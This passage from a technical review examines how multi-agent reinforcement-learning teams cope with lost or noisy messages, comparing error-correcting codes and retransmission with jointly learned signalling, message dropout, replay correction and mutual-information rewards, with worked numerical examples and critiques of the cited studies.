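Unfamiliar input adds to this when the receiver mistakes a gap for a message. Suppose A's bit is 1 in 90% of steps. Without any messages, B scores 0.9 by always guessing 1. Now suppose the link delivers a 0 in place of every lost message, and B, trained on a perfect link, treats that 0 as A's bit. If every message is lost, B always guesses 0 and scores 0.1. B has no less information than it had without messages, so the whole drop comes from mistaking lost messages for real ones.

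Teammates can also fail together when each of them handles silence sensibly. Suppose that a scout tells two others which of two routes is better. The team scores 1 if both take the better route, 0.5 if both take the worse one, and 0 if they split up. Each route is better half the time, and an agent that hears nothing goes left. If each of the two messages is lost independently with probability p, the average score is

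(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) + 0.75p² = 1 − p + 0.75p²

With no messages, the team scores 0.75 because both agents always go left. With a loss rate of two-thirds, it scores only 0.67. The team would do better without messages at any loss rate between one-third and one. If the two messages were always lost or delivered together, the team would score 0.83 at a loss rate of two-thirds. It scores 0.67 instead because sometimes only one message arrives, and the agents then act on different information.

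An experimenter could measure this effect in the same way, by comparing shared with independent losses at the same rate. Links fail independently in the main tests by Hu and colleagues, so their figures include it. In 8m at 90% loss, about half of all messages reach some teammates but not others. Performance drops only a little there, which suggests that marines can fight usefully without all having the same information. This is less likely for fighters who have to hold a line.

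### Noise compared with loss

*Multi Agent Deep Learning with Cooperative Communication* (Simões, Lau and Reis, 2020) was an early study that compared several channel faults. Its agents learned what to send from the receivers' gradients, in four small tasks including a pursuit and a traffic intersection. In separate tests, the channel lost half of the messages, added Gaussian noise, or jumbled messages half of the time, so that the receiver got only their sum or average. Loss did the most harm, and the teams could often compensate for the other two faults. Even with all three faults at once, they did better than teams without communication. The agents trained with these faults present, so the results measure the damage that remains after a team has adapted.

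The ranking partly reflects how severe each fault was. The messages consisted of numbers between −1 and 1, and the noise had a variance of 0.5. With this noise, a bit sent as +1 or −1 and decoded by its sign would be wrong 8% of the time. The factor κ, which scales down the connection between message and action, is 0.84 for this noise and 0.5 for a loss rate of 0.5.

The closest comparison for teams without any protection is *CAV Unsignalised Intersection Crossing with Unreliable Emergent Communication* (2024), by Kontogiorgis and Bouroche, where CAV stands for connected autonomous vehicle. They trained four systems on perfect links in a small traffic junction with up to five cars, then disturbed the messages. One of the systems, CommNet, avoided collisions in 99.8% of episodes on perfect links and 99.4% under the strongest Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Losing 60% of whole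 messages reduced this to 92.1%, which means the share of episodes with a collision rose from 0.2% on perfect links to 7.9%.

Deleting 70% of the numbers inside the messages did less harm, with a success rate of 98.3%, than deleting 30% of the messages entirely, with a success rate of 95.2%. Each message had 128 numbers, so CommNet had probably repeated the same information across many of them. Such repetition protects against noise and partial loss, but not against losing a whole message.

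Kontogiorgis and Bouroche report no floor, so it is hard to judge how bad 92.1% is. CommNet would have lost 11% of the benefit of its messages if the floor were about 30%, as in the junction of Weil and colleagues, and 79% if it were 90%.

The missing floor matters even more for TarMAC, a system in which receivers use attention to weight incoming messages. With partial and whole losses combined, its success rate stayed at 91.4%, while that of GA-Comm, another attention-based system, fell from 99.7% to 90.7%. Kontogiorgis and Bouroche suggest that TarMAC's architecture makes it robust. But TarMAC was also the weakest system on perfect links, and its 91.4% is close to the success rates of CommNet and GA-Comm when many of their messages are lost, so its cars may have made little use of messages even on perfect links. Chance could also explain the result, because each system had only one training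 run.

### Signalling and listening

Researchers can measure communication directly to tell a robust team from one that ignores its messages. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) calls a gain in reward a useful but coarse sign that agents communicate, and warns that some intuitive measures are misleading. It distinguishes positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender has experienced, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does.

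Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, turn both ideas into formulas. They measure signalling by the mutual information between a message m and the sender's history x,

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is high if the sender uses many different messages overall but its history largely determines which one it sends. If A's bit is 0 or 1 equally often and A always sends it correctly, I is 1 bit. If A sends the wrong value 10% of the time, I is 0.53 bits, and if A sends at random, it is zero.

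For listening, they compare the receiver's policy with what it would be without messages:

D_KL( π(a | x) ‖ π̄(a | x′) )

Here x is the receiver's history, x′ is the same history with the messages removed, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Eccles and colleagues obtain π̄ by replacing the messages with zeros and training the network's output on these inputs to predict the ordinary policy as closely as possible. Without this training, the comparison would mix the effect of listening with the effect of unfamiliar input.

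Neither measure is enough alone. If A always sends the correct bit and B ignores it, signalling is at its maximum, listening is zero, and cutting the link does not lower the score. If B listens but always guesses the opposite, both measures are at their maximum and the score is zero. Eccles and colleagues use the measures as training incentives to get communication started, but note that most policies that maximise them earn little reward.

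Eccles and colleagues also tested whether an agent listens by changing the messages it receives. In their Treasure Hunt task, a finder can locate the treasure but not reach it, and a collector can reach it but has to search several tunnels. They took a typical trained pair and replaced the finder's messages with the symbol most strongly linked to one tunnel. The collector then reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when the messages were left unchanged.

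On the same task, teams with a perfect link often failed to use it. Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs without communication, and the best final reward among them was 13. Of 50 pairs that had a working channel but no extra incentive to use it, only 14 beat that score. With incentives for both signalling and listening, 47 did. Dropping messages in one of the 36 pairs that failed to beat 13 without incentives could easily leave its reward unchanged, because the pair may not have been communicating.

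## Reliable links first, or signals learned together with actions

The most conservative way to deal with failed messages is to repair the link and leave the agents unchanged. A team trained on perfect links can then keep its policies, and the engineers who build the radio don't need to know what the messages mean. Supporters of the opposite approach want to train agents over the faulty link, so that they learn what to transmit while they learn how to act.

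### The case for leaving reliability to the network

With an error-detecting code, the receiver can detect a damaged packet and have the sender transmit it again. If each try fails independently with probability 0.5, the chance that all k tries fail is 0.5ᵏ, which is about 3% for five tries and 0.1% for ten. The sender stops once it gets an acknowledgement, so it needs only about two tries on average, and a lost acknowledgement only causes an unnecessary repeat. If there is time for these tries before the agents must act, even a link that loses half its packets delivers almost every message.

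An error-correcting code lets the receiver correct errors without a second transmission. The (7,4) Hamming code adds three parity bits to every four message bits, and the receiver can correct any single flipped bit among the seven. On a link that flips 5% of bits, four unprotected bits arrive intact 81% of the time. With the Hamming code, the receiver recovers all four 96% of the time.

Repeating every bit and taking a majority vote also works, and *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (2026) describes how enough copies remove the noise at the cost of more communication. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that much cheaper codes exist. Every channel has a capacity C, and at any rate below C some code makes errors as rare as the designer likes. For a link that flips bits with probability e,

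C = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

With e = 0.1, the capacity is 0.53, so slightly fewer than two transmitted bits per message bit are enough, but only if the code works on long blocks of data.

Shannon's separation theorem is the main theoretical argument for designing compression and error protection separately. One team of engineers can compress the data into bits without considering the channel, while another protects the bits without considering what they mean. Sahai and Mitter explain in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that this separation loses nothing in the limit of long delays, and that it justifies the layered design of modern networks. With layering, engineers can change a team of agents' policies without replacing the radio, and can run the same policies over any link that is reliable enough. Training is also easier because the agents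 don't have to discover a protocol while learning to cope with noise.

The theorem assumes that the receiver can tolerate long delays and that the data source, the channel and the measure of error are all well behaved. It also assumes that communication is one-way, meaning that what the receiver does with a message doesn't affect what the sender has to report next. Agents that act at every step can't wait for long blocks, and their actions change the world that their teammates are describing.

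### When actions change the next message

Sahai and Mitter show how much the last assumption matters with a system that is unstable without constant correction:

Xₜ₊₁ = λXₜ + Uₜ + Wₜ

Here X is the error (for instance, a machine's distance from its target), U is the controller's correction, and W is a disturbance between −1/2 and 1/2. With λ = 3/2, an uncorrected error grows by half at every step. An observer measures X and reports it to the controller over a link.

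Suppose first that the link carries one bit per step and never fails. The observer reports whether X is positive, and the controller pushes by 3/2 in the opposite direction. If X starts between 0 and 2, it moves to between −1/2 and 7/2, and the correction then brings it to between −2 and 2. The same holds on the negative side, so the error never leaves that range.

Now suppose each packet can carry a number with unlimited precision, but half of all packets are lost. This link has infinite capacity. Whenever a packet arrives, the controller cancels the whole error. During a run of losses, the squared error grows by a factor of 9/4 per step, while the probability of such a run only halves with each step. Since 9/4 × 1/2 = 9/8 is greater than one, the average squared error grows without limit. This link therefore fails at a task that a perfect one-bit link can do.

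The average absolute error stays bounded on the same link, because 3/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 is less than one. Whether the link is good enough therefore depends on how heavily the task penalises large errors. An observer who only watches an already stable system over an equally lossy link doesn't have this problem, because a missed packet doesn't make the next error larger.

Sahai and Mitter propose a different measure, the anytime capacity C_any(α). It is the highest rate at which the probability of any remaining mistake about data at least d steps old is no more than K × 2^(−αd), for some constant K and every delay d. To keep the average of |X|^η bounded, the link must satisfy

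C_any(η log₂ λ) ≥ log₂ λ,

where the sender also learns what the receiver got. For the squared error in the example, the link must carry at least 0.58 bits per step, and the probability of a remaining mistake must fall by a factor of 2.25 per step. On the lossy link it falls only by a factor of two.

Retransmission can still stabilize this system. If a second try fits into each step, the loss rate falls to 0.25, and the product 9/4 × 1/4 = 0.56 is well below one. But the network's designer now has to know how fast errors grow in the task to choose the number of tries. Sahai and Mitter conclude that a layered network should let applications adjust the reliability of their own data streams.

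### Putting the channel inside training

Shannon's co-author Warren Weaver distinguished three problems in communication: the technical problem of getting symbols across accurately, the semantic problem of conveying the intended meaning, and the effectiveness problem of changing the receiver's conduct in the desired way. Codes and retransmission deal with the technical problem. *Effective Communications* argues that teams should train directly on the effectiveness problem, with the reward as the measure of success. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) makes a similar case for teams of language-model agents. When the network treats a message's content as given, it has no information about which part will affect the receiver's next step, so it can't protect that part better than the rest.

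*Learning-based physical layer communications for multi-agent collaboration* (Mostaani, Simeone and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on a rendezvous task. Two agents start at random on a 4 × 4 grid and have to enter a corner cell at the same time. They earn 3 points if they succeed and 1 point if one arrives alone, and either event ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, so early arrival is worth more. Each agent knows only its own position. At every step, it moves or waits and sends B bits to the other agent. The channel flips each bit with probability q, and the bits arrive one step later.

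Each agent keeps two tables of Q-values. One holds a value for every move given the agent's position and the incoming message, and the other holds a value for every message given the agent's position. The agent updates both tables from the shared reward alone, and a bonus encourages it to try choices it has rarely made. No gradient has to pass through the channel. The agents have no memory, which Mostaani and colleagues acknowledge is not optimal.

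In the separate design, an agent sends its position as a four-bit number, protected by a standard code of length B. The receiver decodes it, treats the result as correct, and learns its moves with the same Q-learning method. With B = 7, this design did well when the channel flipped 5% of bits. At higher rates, the learned signals led to higher returns after enough training, and at q = 0.2 the separate design's return fell during training. Mostaani and colleagues show the returns as learning curves averaged over 50 runs and give no single figure for the gain.

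The learned signals had two useful properties. The agents often sent the same message from cells at the same distance from the goal, such as the two cells next to it. With six bits and no noise, their messages carried almost 30% less information about position than the separate design's, and the reduction was larger with noise. The agents also learned what engineers call unequal error protection, using messages that differed in more bits for positions that were important to tell apart, especially near the goal.

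Sending less can help a lot because it leaves more bits for correcting errors. With q = 0.2, a four-bit position protected by a (7,4) Hamming code arrives correctly only 58% of the time. If the agent used all seven bits to repeat whether it was next to the goal, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time.

### A guide, a scout and three channels

*Effective Communications* splits one decision maker into two. A guide sees a grid with a scout and a treasure on it but can't move. The scout has 16 possible moves, of one or two cells in various directions, but sees only the guide's signal. The team loses a point at each step until the scout reaches the treasure, which earns 10 points. In some tests, 5% of moves end in a random neighbouring cell. The guide can use the channel seven or ten times per step.

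The study tested a channel that flips bits, one that adds Gaussian noise, and one that switches between weak and strong Gaussian noise, as occasional interference from a nearby transmitter might cause. When the guide sent bits, both agents learned by deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. When the guide could send any real numbers within a limit on average power, it used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous actions. Each agent treated the other as part of the environment. Training ran for 500,000 episodes, and convergence was slow on the bit-flipping channel.

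For comparison, a single agent learned the task with a perfect view and no channel. The agent's chosen move was then encoded in four bits, protected with the (7,4) Hamming code and sent to the scout. One version assigned codewords to moves at random. Another gave similar codewords to similar moves, so that a decoding error would often produce nearly the right move.

The jointly trained team needed fewer steps than either version on all three channels. Its advantage over separate design was larger on the channel with bursts of noise than on the one with steady noise. With the Hamming code, each of the 16 moves corresponds to eight of the 128 words that the scout can receive, but the learned mapping was very uneven. In one episode on a channel that flipped 20% of bits, the scout made a move close to the best one despite two flipped bits.

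Allowing the guide to send real numbers instead of bits improved the team's results further, mostly when the noise was strong. Judging by capacity, the gain should have been larger under weak noise, because the two kinds of signal have nearly the same capacity under strong noise and differ only as the noise weakens. The result fits Sahai and Mitter's point that capacity alone is a poor measure of how useful a link will be for control.

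The study also tested codes without a grid to cross. A sender and a receiver had to convey blocks of bits over Gaussian noise, again learning from reward without a model of the channel. DDPG beat the Hamming code by 1.24 decibels on average, and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, beat it by 2.58. Adding a critic, which estimates how good each outcome is compared with the average, raised the gain to 3.70 decibels, a factor of about 2.3. Computing the learned signals took about 13% longer than using the Hamming code.

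### How gradients cross a link that sends bits

Gradients from the receiver usually train a sender faster than reward alone, but they can't pass through a threshold that turns a number into a bit. Except at the jump between 0 and 1, a small change in the input doesn't change the output, so the derivative is zero. Several methods replace this zero with a more useful derivative.

The noise-and-threshold unit of Foerster and colleagues, described earlier, applies the threshold only after training. During training, the receiver gets Logistic(m + n), where m is the sender's output and n is the noise. In most of their experiments the noise had a standard deviation of 2. They estimate that two values must be six standard deviations apart, or 12, for the receiver to distinguish them reliably. The useful range of the logistic function is only about 10 wide, so a message can carry roughly one bit.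 Noise pushes an output of 0.5 below zero 40% of the time, but an output of 6 only 0.1% of the time, so the sender learns to use large positive and negative values. In the switch riddle, a sender trained without noise used values near the middle, where rounding to bits would lose most of their information.

A drawback of this unit is that receivers train on real numbers and then have to act on bits. The pseudo-gradient method of Weil and colleagues sends real bits from the start:

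1. The sender computes m and transmits +1 if m is positive and −1 otherwise.
2. The receiver acts on the bit, and training works out how its error would change if the bit were slightly larger.
3. The sender multiplies this by the derivative of tanh(m), a smooth curve from −1 to 1, as if it had sent tanh(m).

At m = 0.4 the derivative is 0.86, so the receiver's feedback can easily change which bit the sender learns to send. At m = 3 the derivative is only 0.01, so feedback can hardly change the bit. A simpler version, the straight-through estimator, uses a derivative of 1 everywhere.

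The Gumbel-softmax method makes the choice of bit random and then smooths it. For a single bit, it amounts to

m = Logistic((x + g₁ − g₂)/τ),

where x is the sender's output, g₁ and g₂ are random draws from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is a setting called the temperature. As τ approaches zero, m becomes a true bit that equals 1 with probability Logistic(x). Suppose x = 1 and g₁ − g₂ = −0.4. With τ = 1, m is 0.65 and its derivative with respect to x is 0.23. With τ = 0.1, m is 0.998, very nearly a bit, but the derivative falls to 0.02. A low temperature therefore gives the receiver realistic messages and usually gives the sender little feedback.

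*An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods within the same learning system and added a new one, which sends the thresholded bit of m + n during training but uses the derivative of Logistic(m + n). The new method did best or nearly best in every experiment and was the only one that did not fail in any environment.

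All these methods use the derivative of a function that the channel doesn't apply, so the sender's feedback is biased. *RAVEN* (2026) identifies this bias as what limits methods such as DIAL on channels with only a few possible messages.

### Making a discrete channel act like added noise

In *Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise*, Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues (2020) removed the bias by randomising the encoding. Suppose the channel can carry |M| different messages, and let δ = 1/|M|. The sender's network produces a number z between 0 and 1. The sender and receiver share a random number ε between −δ/2 and δ/2, which they can generate separately if their random number generators start from the same seed.

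1. The sender adds ε to z and rounds the sum to the nearest multiple of δ, which is mδ.
2. The sender transmits the whole number m.
3. The receiver computes ẑ = mδ − ε.

Take a channel with four messages, so that δ = 0.25, and let z = 0.30. If ε is 0.05, the sum is 0.35, which rounds to 0.25. The sender transmits 1, and the receiver gets ẑ = 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. If ε is 0.10, the sum is 0.40, which rounds to 0.50. The sender transmits 2, and the receiver gets 0.40. Over all values of ε, ẑ averages exactly 0.30, and its error is uniform between −0.125 and 0.125. (The formula that Freed and colleagues print for ẑ contains an extra δ/2, which would shift every value upwards.)

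The distribution of this error is the same for every z, apart from a wrap-around at the ends of the range, where values near 0 and near 1 share a message. The system therefore behaves like ẑ = z + e, where e is random noise that doesn't depend on z. The derivative of ẑ with respect to z is 1, so if a small increase in ẑ would reduce the receiver's error at a rate of 2, the sender is trained as if a small increase in z would reduce it at the same rate. For any one value of ε, a small increase in z usually leaves the message unchanged, but the gradient is correct on average.

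If the channel also damages messages in an unknown way, the error may depend on which message the agent sent, and therefore on z. To prevent this, Freed and colleagues have the sender scramble the messages at each step with a random reordering of the message set, which the receiver knows and reverses. A damaged message is then equally likely to turn into any of the wrong ones, however the channel damages it. They also place z on a circle, which removes the wrap-around problem. The receiver gets z rotated by a random angle that doesn't depend on z, so the derivative is again available.

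A drawback of scrambling is that one flipped bit can move the received value anywhere on the circle. So, unlike the agents of Mostaani and colleagues, these agents can't arrange their codewords to make common errors harmless.

In the main test, two agents on a 10 × 10 grid had to reach goals that only the other agent could see. Each sent ten four-bit elements per step. The channel flipped zeros with probability 0.1 and ones with probability 0.05, which damages about 27% of the elements. Agents that learned their messages from reward alone failed completely. Those that used the scrambled encoding learned the task, though more slowly and less well than on a perfect channel. In a second task, agents could see a goal only from its own cell or a neighbouring one. Both methods struggled, even though the channel flipped only 1–2% of bits. Unbiased gradients therefore do not guarantee that a team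 will learn on a noisy link.

### Bit errors in a mixed robot team

Seraj, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination*, trained teams whose members have different abilities. In the test with noise, two robots on a 5 × 5 grid searched for a prey that only a third robot, which had no sensors, could capture. The robots used Gumbel-softmax to turn their messages into 16 bits, and the channel flipped bits at a rate that depended on the signal-to-noise ratio s:

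| Channel | Bit error rate | Calculated rate at 3.24 decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Same noise on every link | Q(√(2s)) | 2.0% |
| Signal weakens with distance D | Q(√(2s/D)) | 15% at a distance of four cells |
| Signal weaker between different types of robot | Q(√(0.8 × 2s)) | 3.3% |

Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.24 decibels (s = 2.1), the team on the first channel performed 4.57% worse than on a perfect channel. When the noise was stronger than the signal, the team needed nearly as many steps (about 20) as a team without communication. Differences between robot types did little additional harm. Distance did much more harm, even at high signal-to-noise ratios, but the team still did better than without messages as long as the ratio in decibels was positive.

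At a ratio of 3.24 decibels, which Seraj and colleagues describe as poor, only one bit in 50 is wrong and 72% of messages arrive intact. Their formula for distance makes the noise vary, but it also raises the average error rate wherever robots are more than one cell apart. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, though they take the result as a sign that the system is sensitive to variation in the noise.

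They did not compare their system with one that used an error-correcting code. Two blocks of the (7,4) Hamming code would fit into 16 bits and carry eight bits of data, more than the five needed for the prey's position on a 5 × 5 grid. With 2% of bits flipped, both blocks would be decoded correctly 98% of the time. A conventional code might have done as well on the first channel.

### How strong the separate designs were

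Where researchers did compare the two approaches, the separate design was often a weak baseline. Mostaani and colleagues used one that encoded four bits of position as seven transmitted bits, a rate of 0.57. It did well when the link flipped 5% of bits, where Shannon's formula gives a capacity of 0.71. The capacity falls to 0.53 at 10% and 0.28 at 20%. At 20%, the learned signals were therefore compared with a design whose rate was about twice what any code could carry reliably over that link.

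An engineer who knew the task could have shortened the messages by hand and protected them with a standard code. Content and protection would still be handled separately, but the content would now depend on the channel. Neither Mostaani and colleagues nor *Effective Communications* tested such a design or retransmission.

*Effective Communications* raises a more basic objection to the rendezvous result, that independently trained agents could earn more in that task without any messages. For example, agents that can count steps could agree in advance to enter the goal on the sixth step, which leaves enough time to reach it from any cell. They would always earn the full 3 points, worth about 1.6 after discounting. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the channel was worth using, only that one way of using it was better than another.

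The guide and scout do need their channel, since the scout would otherwise move at random. But in that experiment, the jointly trained team needed more steps than a separate design in which the guide sent the moves of the shortest path, protected by the same Hamming code. *Effective Communications* attributes the gap to the limits of its neural networks and the difficulty of learning under noise. Joint training outperformed only a separately *learned* policy. A simple program can compute the shortest path on an open grid, but joint training may matter more in tasks where nobody can compute the best actions.

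The gains of 1.24 to 3.70 decibels are over standard Hamming decoding, which first rounds each received number to a bit and so discards information about how uncertain that bit was. The learned receiver could use this information. The Hamming code is also far less efficient than modern codes, which come close to capacity on long blocks. But agents with a deadline can't wait for long blocks, so a short code is a fair baseline, though stronger short codes exist.

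*Reinforcement Learning for Jointly Optimal Coding and Control Policies* (2024) shows that Q-learning can, in principle, learn a code and a control policy together and reach a nearly optimal combination over a noisy channel. The result covers one sender and one controller, and requires feedback about the channel's output.

Teams in practice may never discover such a code. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) compared learned and hand-designed senders in simulated physical tasks, with each sending exactly two bits per decision. The hand-designed sender did better. A learning team scored 0.857 when it started with the receiver from a hand-designed system and 0.562 when it started from scratch. The learned channel could therefore represent and maintain a good protocol, but the team had difficulty finding one. The channel was limited by the number of bits rather than by noise,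 but a team on a noisy link could also start with a conventional code and adapt it to the task through training.

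## Training the team on failing messages

Engineers can also leave the link as it is and let messages fail during training, so that the agents learn from the reward which responses work. This doesn't make messages longer, and nobody has to write a rule for each kind of failure.

In the earlier case, where A's bit is 1 in 90% of steps, suppose that B has no memory and a lost message reaches it as 0. If A sends +1 or −1, B should follow any message that arrives and guess 1 otherwise, which scores 1 − 0.1p at loss rate p. This rule is best at every loss rate, so B can learn it at p = 0.2 and still use it at p = 0.9. If A sends 1 or 0 instead, B can't tell a lost message from a real 0, and the best rule depends on the loss rate. B should guess 0 when it receives 0 if p is below 1/9, and otherwise always guess 1. If B trains at p = 0.05, it scores 0.955 at that rate but only 0.1 when every message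 is lost.

Training on failures can also solve problems that no receiver could solve alone. In the example of the scout and the two routes, agents at a loss rate of two-thirds scored 0.67 by following the scout whenever they heard from it and 0.75 by always going left. A team that trains at this loss rate can therefore learn to ignore the scout, but it would then still score 0.75 instead of 1 on a perfect link. When agents have to match each other's actions, the best policy depends on how often messages fail, even if every agent can tell when a message is missing.

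### Message dropout

*Message-Dropout* (Kim, Cho and Sung, 2019) adapts dropout, a standard technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network during training so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to make learning easier in large teams, where an agent's own observation becomes a small part of its input. Robustness to broken links was a second benefit.

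In their main experiments, each agent sends its raw observation to all the others and learns Q-values from what it sees and receives. The algorithm stores every step in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience from which it repeatedly draws samples for training. For each sample, it deletes each teammate's message with probability p by replacing it with zeros. It never deletes the agent's own observation. With three agents, agent 1 trains on four kinds of input:

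(o₁, m₂, m₃), (o₁, m₂, 0), (o₁, 0, m₃) and (o₁, 0, 0)

With N agents there are 2ᴺ⁻¹ combinations, from full communication to none. (The formula that Kim and colleagues print for the random mask would keep messages with probability p, but their text makes clear that p is the chance of deletion.)

In use, when all messages arrive, they would contribute more to the network's first layer than they did on average in training. Kim and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weights on messages by 1 − p, so that with p = 0.2 the layer computes

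W_o o + 0.8 W_m m + b

This correction suits a perfect link. If the link loses 20% of messages, the inputs already resemble those in training, so the correction reduces the messages' average contribution to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of its full size, compared with 0.8 during training.

Deleting whole messages worked better than deleting single numbers. A message in the pursuit task has 147 numbers. If the algorithm deleted each one with probability 0.2, it would practically never delete them all, so the agent would get almost no practice acting without a teammate's message. Also deleting parts of the agent's own observation slowed learning when the algorithm deleted whole blocks, and prevented learning when it deleted single numbers.

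Six or eight pursuers on a grid had to surround two evaders, and each pursuer could see only three cells in each direction. Over seven training runs per setting, message dropout rates of 0.2 to 0.3 in training worked best, though results were similar from 0.2 to 0.5. Teams trained with these rates caught more evaders than teams trained with all messages or with none, even though every message arrived in this test. With eight pursuers, the team trained with all messages did worse than the team without communication, probably because its input was too large to learn from. Dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5 also helped in a navigation task with eight or ten agents.

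Kim and colleagues then broke links in the pursuit task after training. With half the links broken, the dropout team still did better than the other two. With all links broken, it did better than the team trained with all messages but worse than the team trained without any. Dropout had therefore made the team more robust to broken links, but its agents had not learned to act alone as well as agents that had always done so.

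One possible reason is that the algorithm deletes messages only from stored samples. Every message arrives while the agents gather experience, so they practise acting without messages only in situations that a well-informed team reaches. A pursuer that has received no messages for ten steps may be in a situation that such a team never reaches.

### Stored messages in an outdated code

Stored experience becomes misleading when a learned message changes its meaning during training, a problem that raw observations don't have because their meaning is fixed. Suppose that A first sends "1" for a bit of 1 and later switches to "0". If a fraction f of the steps in the replay buffer comes from the old code, the average dependence of message on bit in B's training data is α = 1 − 2f. B finds no connection between messages and bits when f = 0.5, and learns the outdated code when f is higher.

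Discarding old experience would solve this, but the team would then need many more steps in the environment. Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, rewrite the stored messages instead:

1. The algorithm draws a past step from the buffer, including what the sender observed.
2. It computes the message that the sender's current policy would produce from that observation.
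3. It passes this message through a model of the channel and gives the result to the receiver in place of the stored one.

The rest of the stored step remains valid because a message affects the environment only through the receiver's action, and the buffer already contains that action and its reward. The correction needs the sender's observation and policy, which are available in centralised training.

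If agents pass messages along a chain, the algorithm has to correct them in order, since each message depends on the one before. In one task, a listener had to go to the target, which was one of four landmarks. Three speakers each knew one colour that was not the target's, and only the last speaker could talk to the listener. Correcting each message separately brought no clear improvement in 20 training runs, but correcting them in order made learning much faster and the final result better.

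In a simpler task, a speaker sees which of five landmarks is the target and guides a listener to it. Without the correction, teams reliably reached only about four of the five landmarks. With it, they reached all five more often. Ahilan and Dayan also tested a channel that lost 25% of messages, which the listener received as zeros. The algorithm rewrote each stored message and deleted the new version with probability 0.25, whether or not the original had arrived. Teams again did better than without the correction. In another version, the algorithm rewrote the messages as if none were lost, so the listener trained only on complete messages but still had to act on incomplete ones. This sped up early learning but ended up about level with no correction.

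The version with losses is in effect message dropout with an up-to-date code. The team trained with losses was also much more robust than one trained on a perfect link when Ahilan and Dayan varied the loss rate. They were surprised that the team learned a good policy despite losing a quarter of its messages. They suggest that a listener who can sense its own velocity may keep going when it hears nothing, which is usually right because the target stays the same throughout an episode. Ahilan and Dayan did not test agents with memory, which they left to future work.

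### Rewarding agents for using intact messages

Dropout leaves it to the agents to find out which inputs are useful. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* adds a reward for acting on intact messages and a penalty for acting on damaged ones. A link indicator ι records whether the message from agent j to agent i is intact (1) or damaged (0), and the receiver gets ι × m. During training, the indicator comes from a prior over failures,

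ι = f(s),

where s is the part of the state that matters for the link, such as the distance between the two agents. Engineers can write f by hand or train a classifier to predict it. Message dropout is the special case in which ι is 0 with a fixed probability, and the study uses this version with a probability of 0.2 by default.

The added terms use mutual information, as Eccles and colleagues did for signalling, but here it is measured between a message and the receiver's action. It is difficult to calculate exactly, so one trained network estimates it for intact messages and another for damaged ones.

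For intact messages, a network T scores pairs of messages and actions. It learns to give high scores to pairs from the same step and low scores to pairs that combine a message with an action from another step. The estimate is

I_JSD = E_same[ −sp(−T(m, a)) ] − E_mixed[ sp(T(m, a)) ], with sp(z) = log(1 + eᶻ)

JSD stands for Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If B ignores A's message, the two kinds of pair look alike, the best score for every pair is zero, and the estimate is −1.39. If B always copies a bit that is 0 or 1 equally often, the estimate rises to −0.95. The study describes the estimate as a lower bound on mutual information. Because it is never positive, it is a poor guide to the actual amount, but it rises as the action follows the message more closely.

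For damaged messages, a second network q learns to predict the action from the message. The estimate, known as CLUB (contrastive log-ratio upper bound), compares how well this prediction fits actions from the same step and from other steps:

I_CLUB = E_same[ log q(a | m) ] − E_mixed[ log q(a | m) ]

It is zero if the message has no bearing on the action, and it is an upper bound on the mutual information if q predicts perfectly. The reward that the agents learn from is then

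r̃ = r + Σ [ α ι I_JSD − β (1 − ι) I_CLUB ],

summed over every link. The weights α and β (unrelated to the earlier α and β) are small, 0.01 and 0.001 in the chase task Simple_Tag.

### What the extra reward achieved

The study tested each term separately in Simple_Tag with three predators. All four teams trained with a dropout rate of 0.2. The table gives the mean reward over 100 episodes and its standard deviation.

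| Training | All messages arrive | Heavy loss with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout only | 70.3 ± 65.9 | 68.7 ± 64.3 |
| With the term for intact messages | 81.3 ± 75.2 | 81.7 ± 73.3 |
| With the term for damaged messages | 120.5 ± 82.1 | 120.4 ± 78.7 |
| With both terms | 134.7 ± 89.9 | 138.0 ± 88.1 |

The standard deviations are larger than the gains because the prey escapes in some episodes and the predators catch it repeatedly in others. Each average over 100 episodes has a standard error of only seven to nine points, so the overall gain of 64 points is too large to be chance variation between episodes. The 11 points from the first term alone could be chance, and so could the 14 points from adding it to the second. Adding the terms' separate gains to dropout's score gives 131.5, close to the 134.7 that they achieved together, so the results are only weak evidence for the study's claim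 that the terms reinforce each other. The ranking is also uncertain because each method was trained only once.

In this task, neither term made the team noticeably more robust. The team trained with dropout alone scored about the same with and without message loss, and adding the terms raised both scores equally. Even on a perfect link, the full method scored 134.7, while the team trained without any failures scored 75.9. Most of this gain must have come from something other than recovery from lost messages.

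The formulas suggest a possible explanation. A damaged message reaches the receiver as zeros, which contain no information, so on average the second term has nothing to reduce. But for a single step, the estimate is positive if the action is common and negative if it is unusual. If the algorithm subtracts this estimate from the reward at each step, it favours unusual actions and so encourages exploration. The study didn't test this explanation, which it could have done by comparing the term with an ordinary exploration bonus.

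Dropout's score of about 70 is close to the 71.2 that the team trained without messages scored under heavy loss, so dropout may have taught the predators little more than to ignore one another. A measure of listening, such as the one from Eccles and colleagues, could show whether this happened, but the study doesn't report one.

Larger teams provide better evidence of robustness. Each cell below gives the reward when all messages arrive, followed by the reward under heavy loss.

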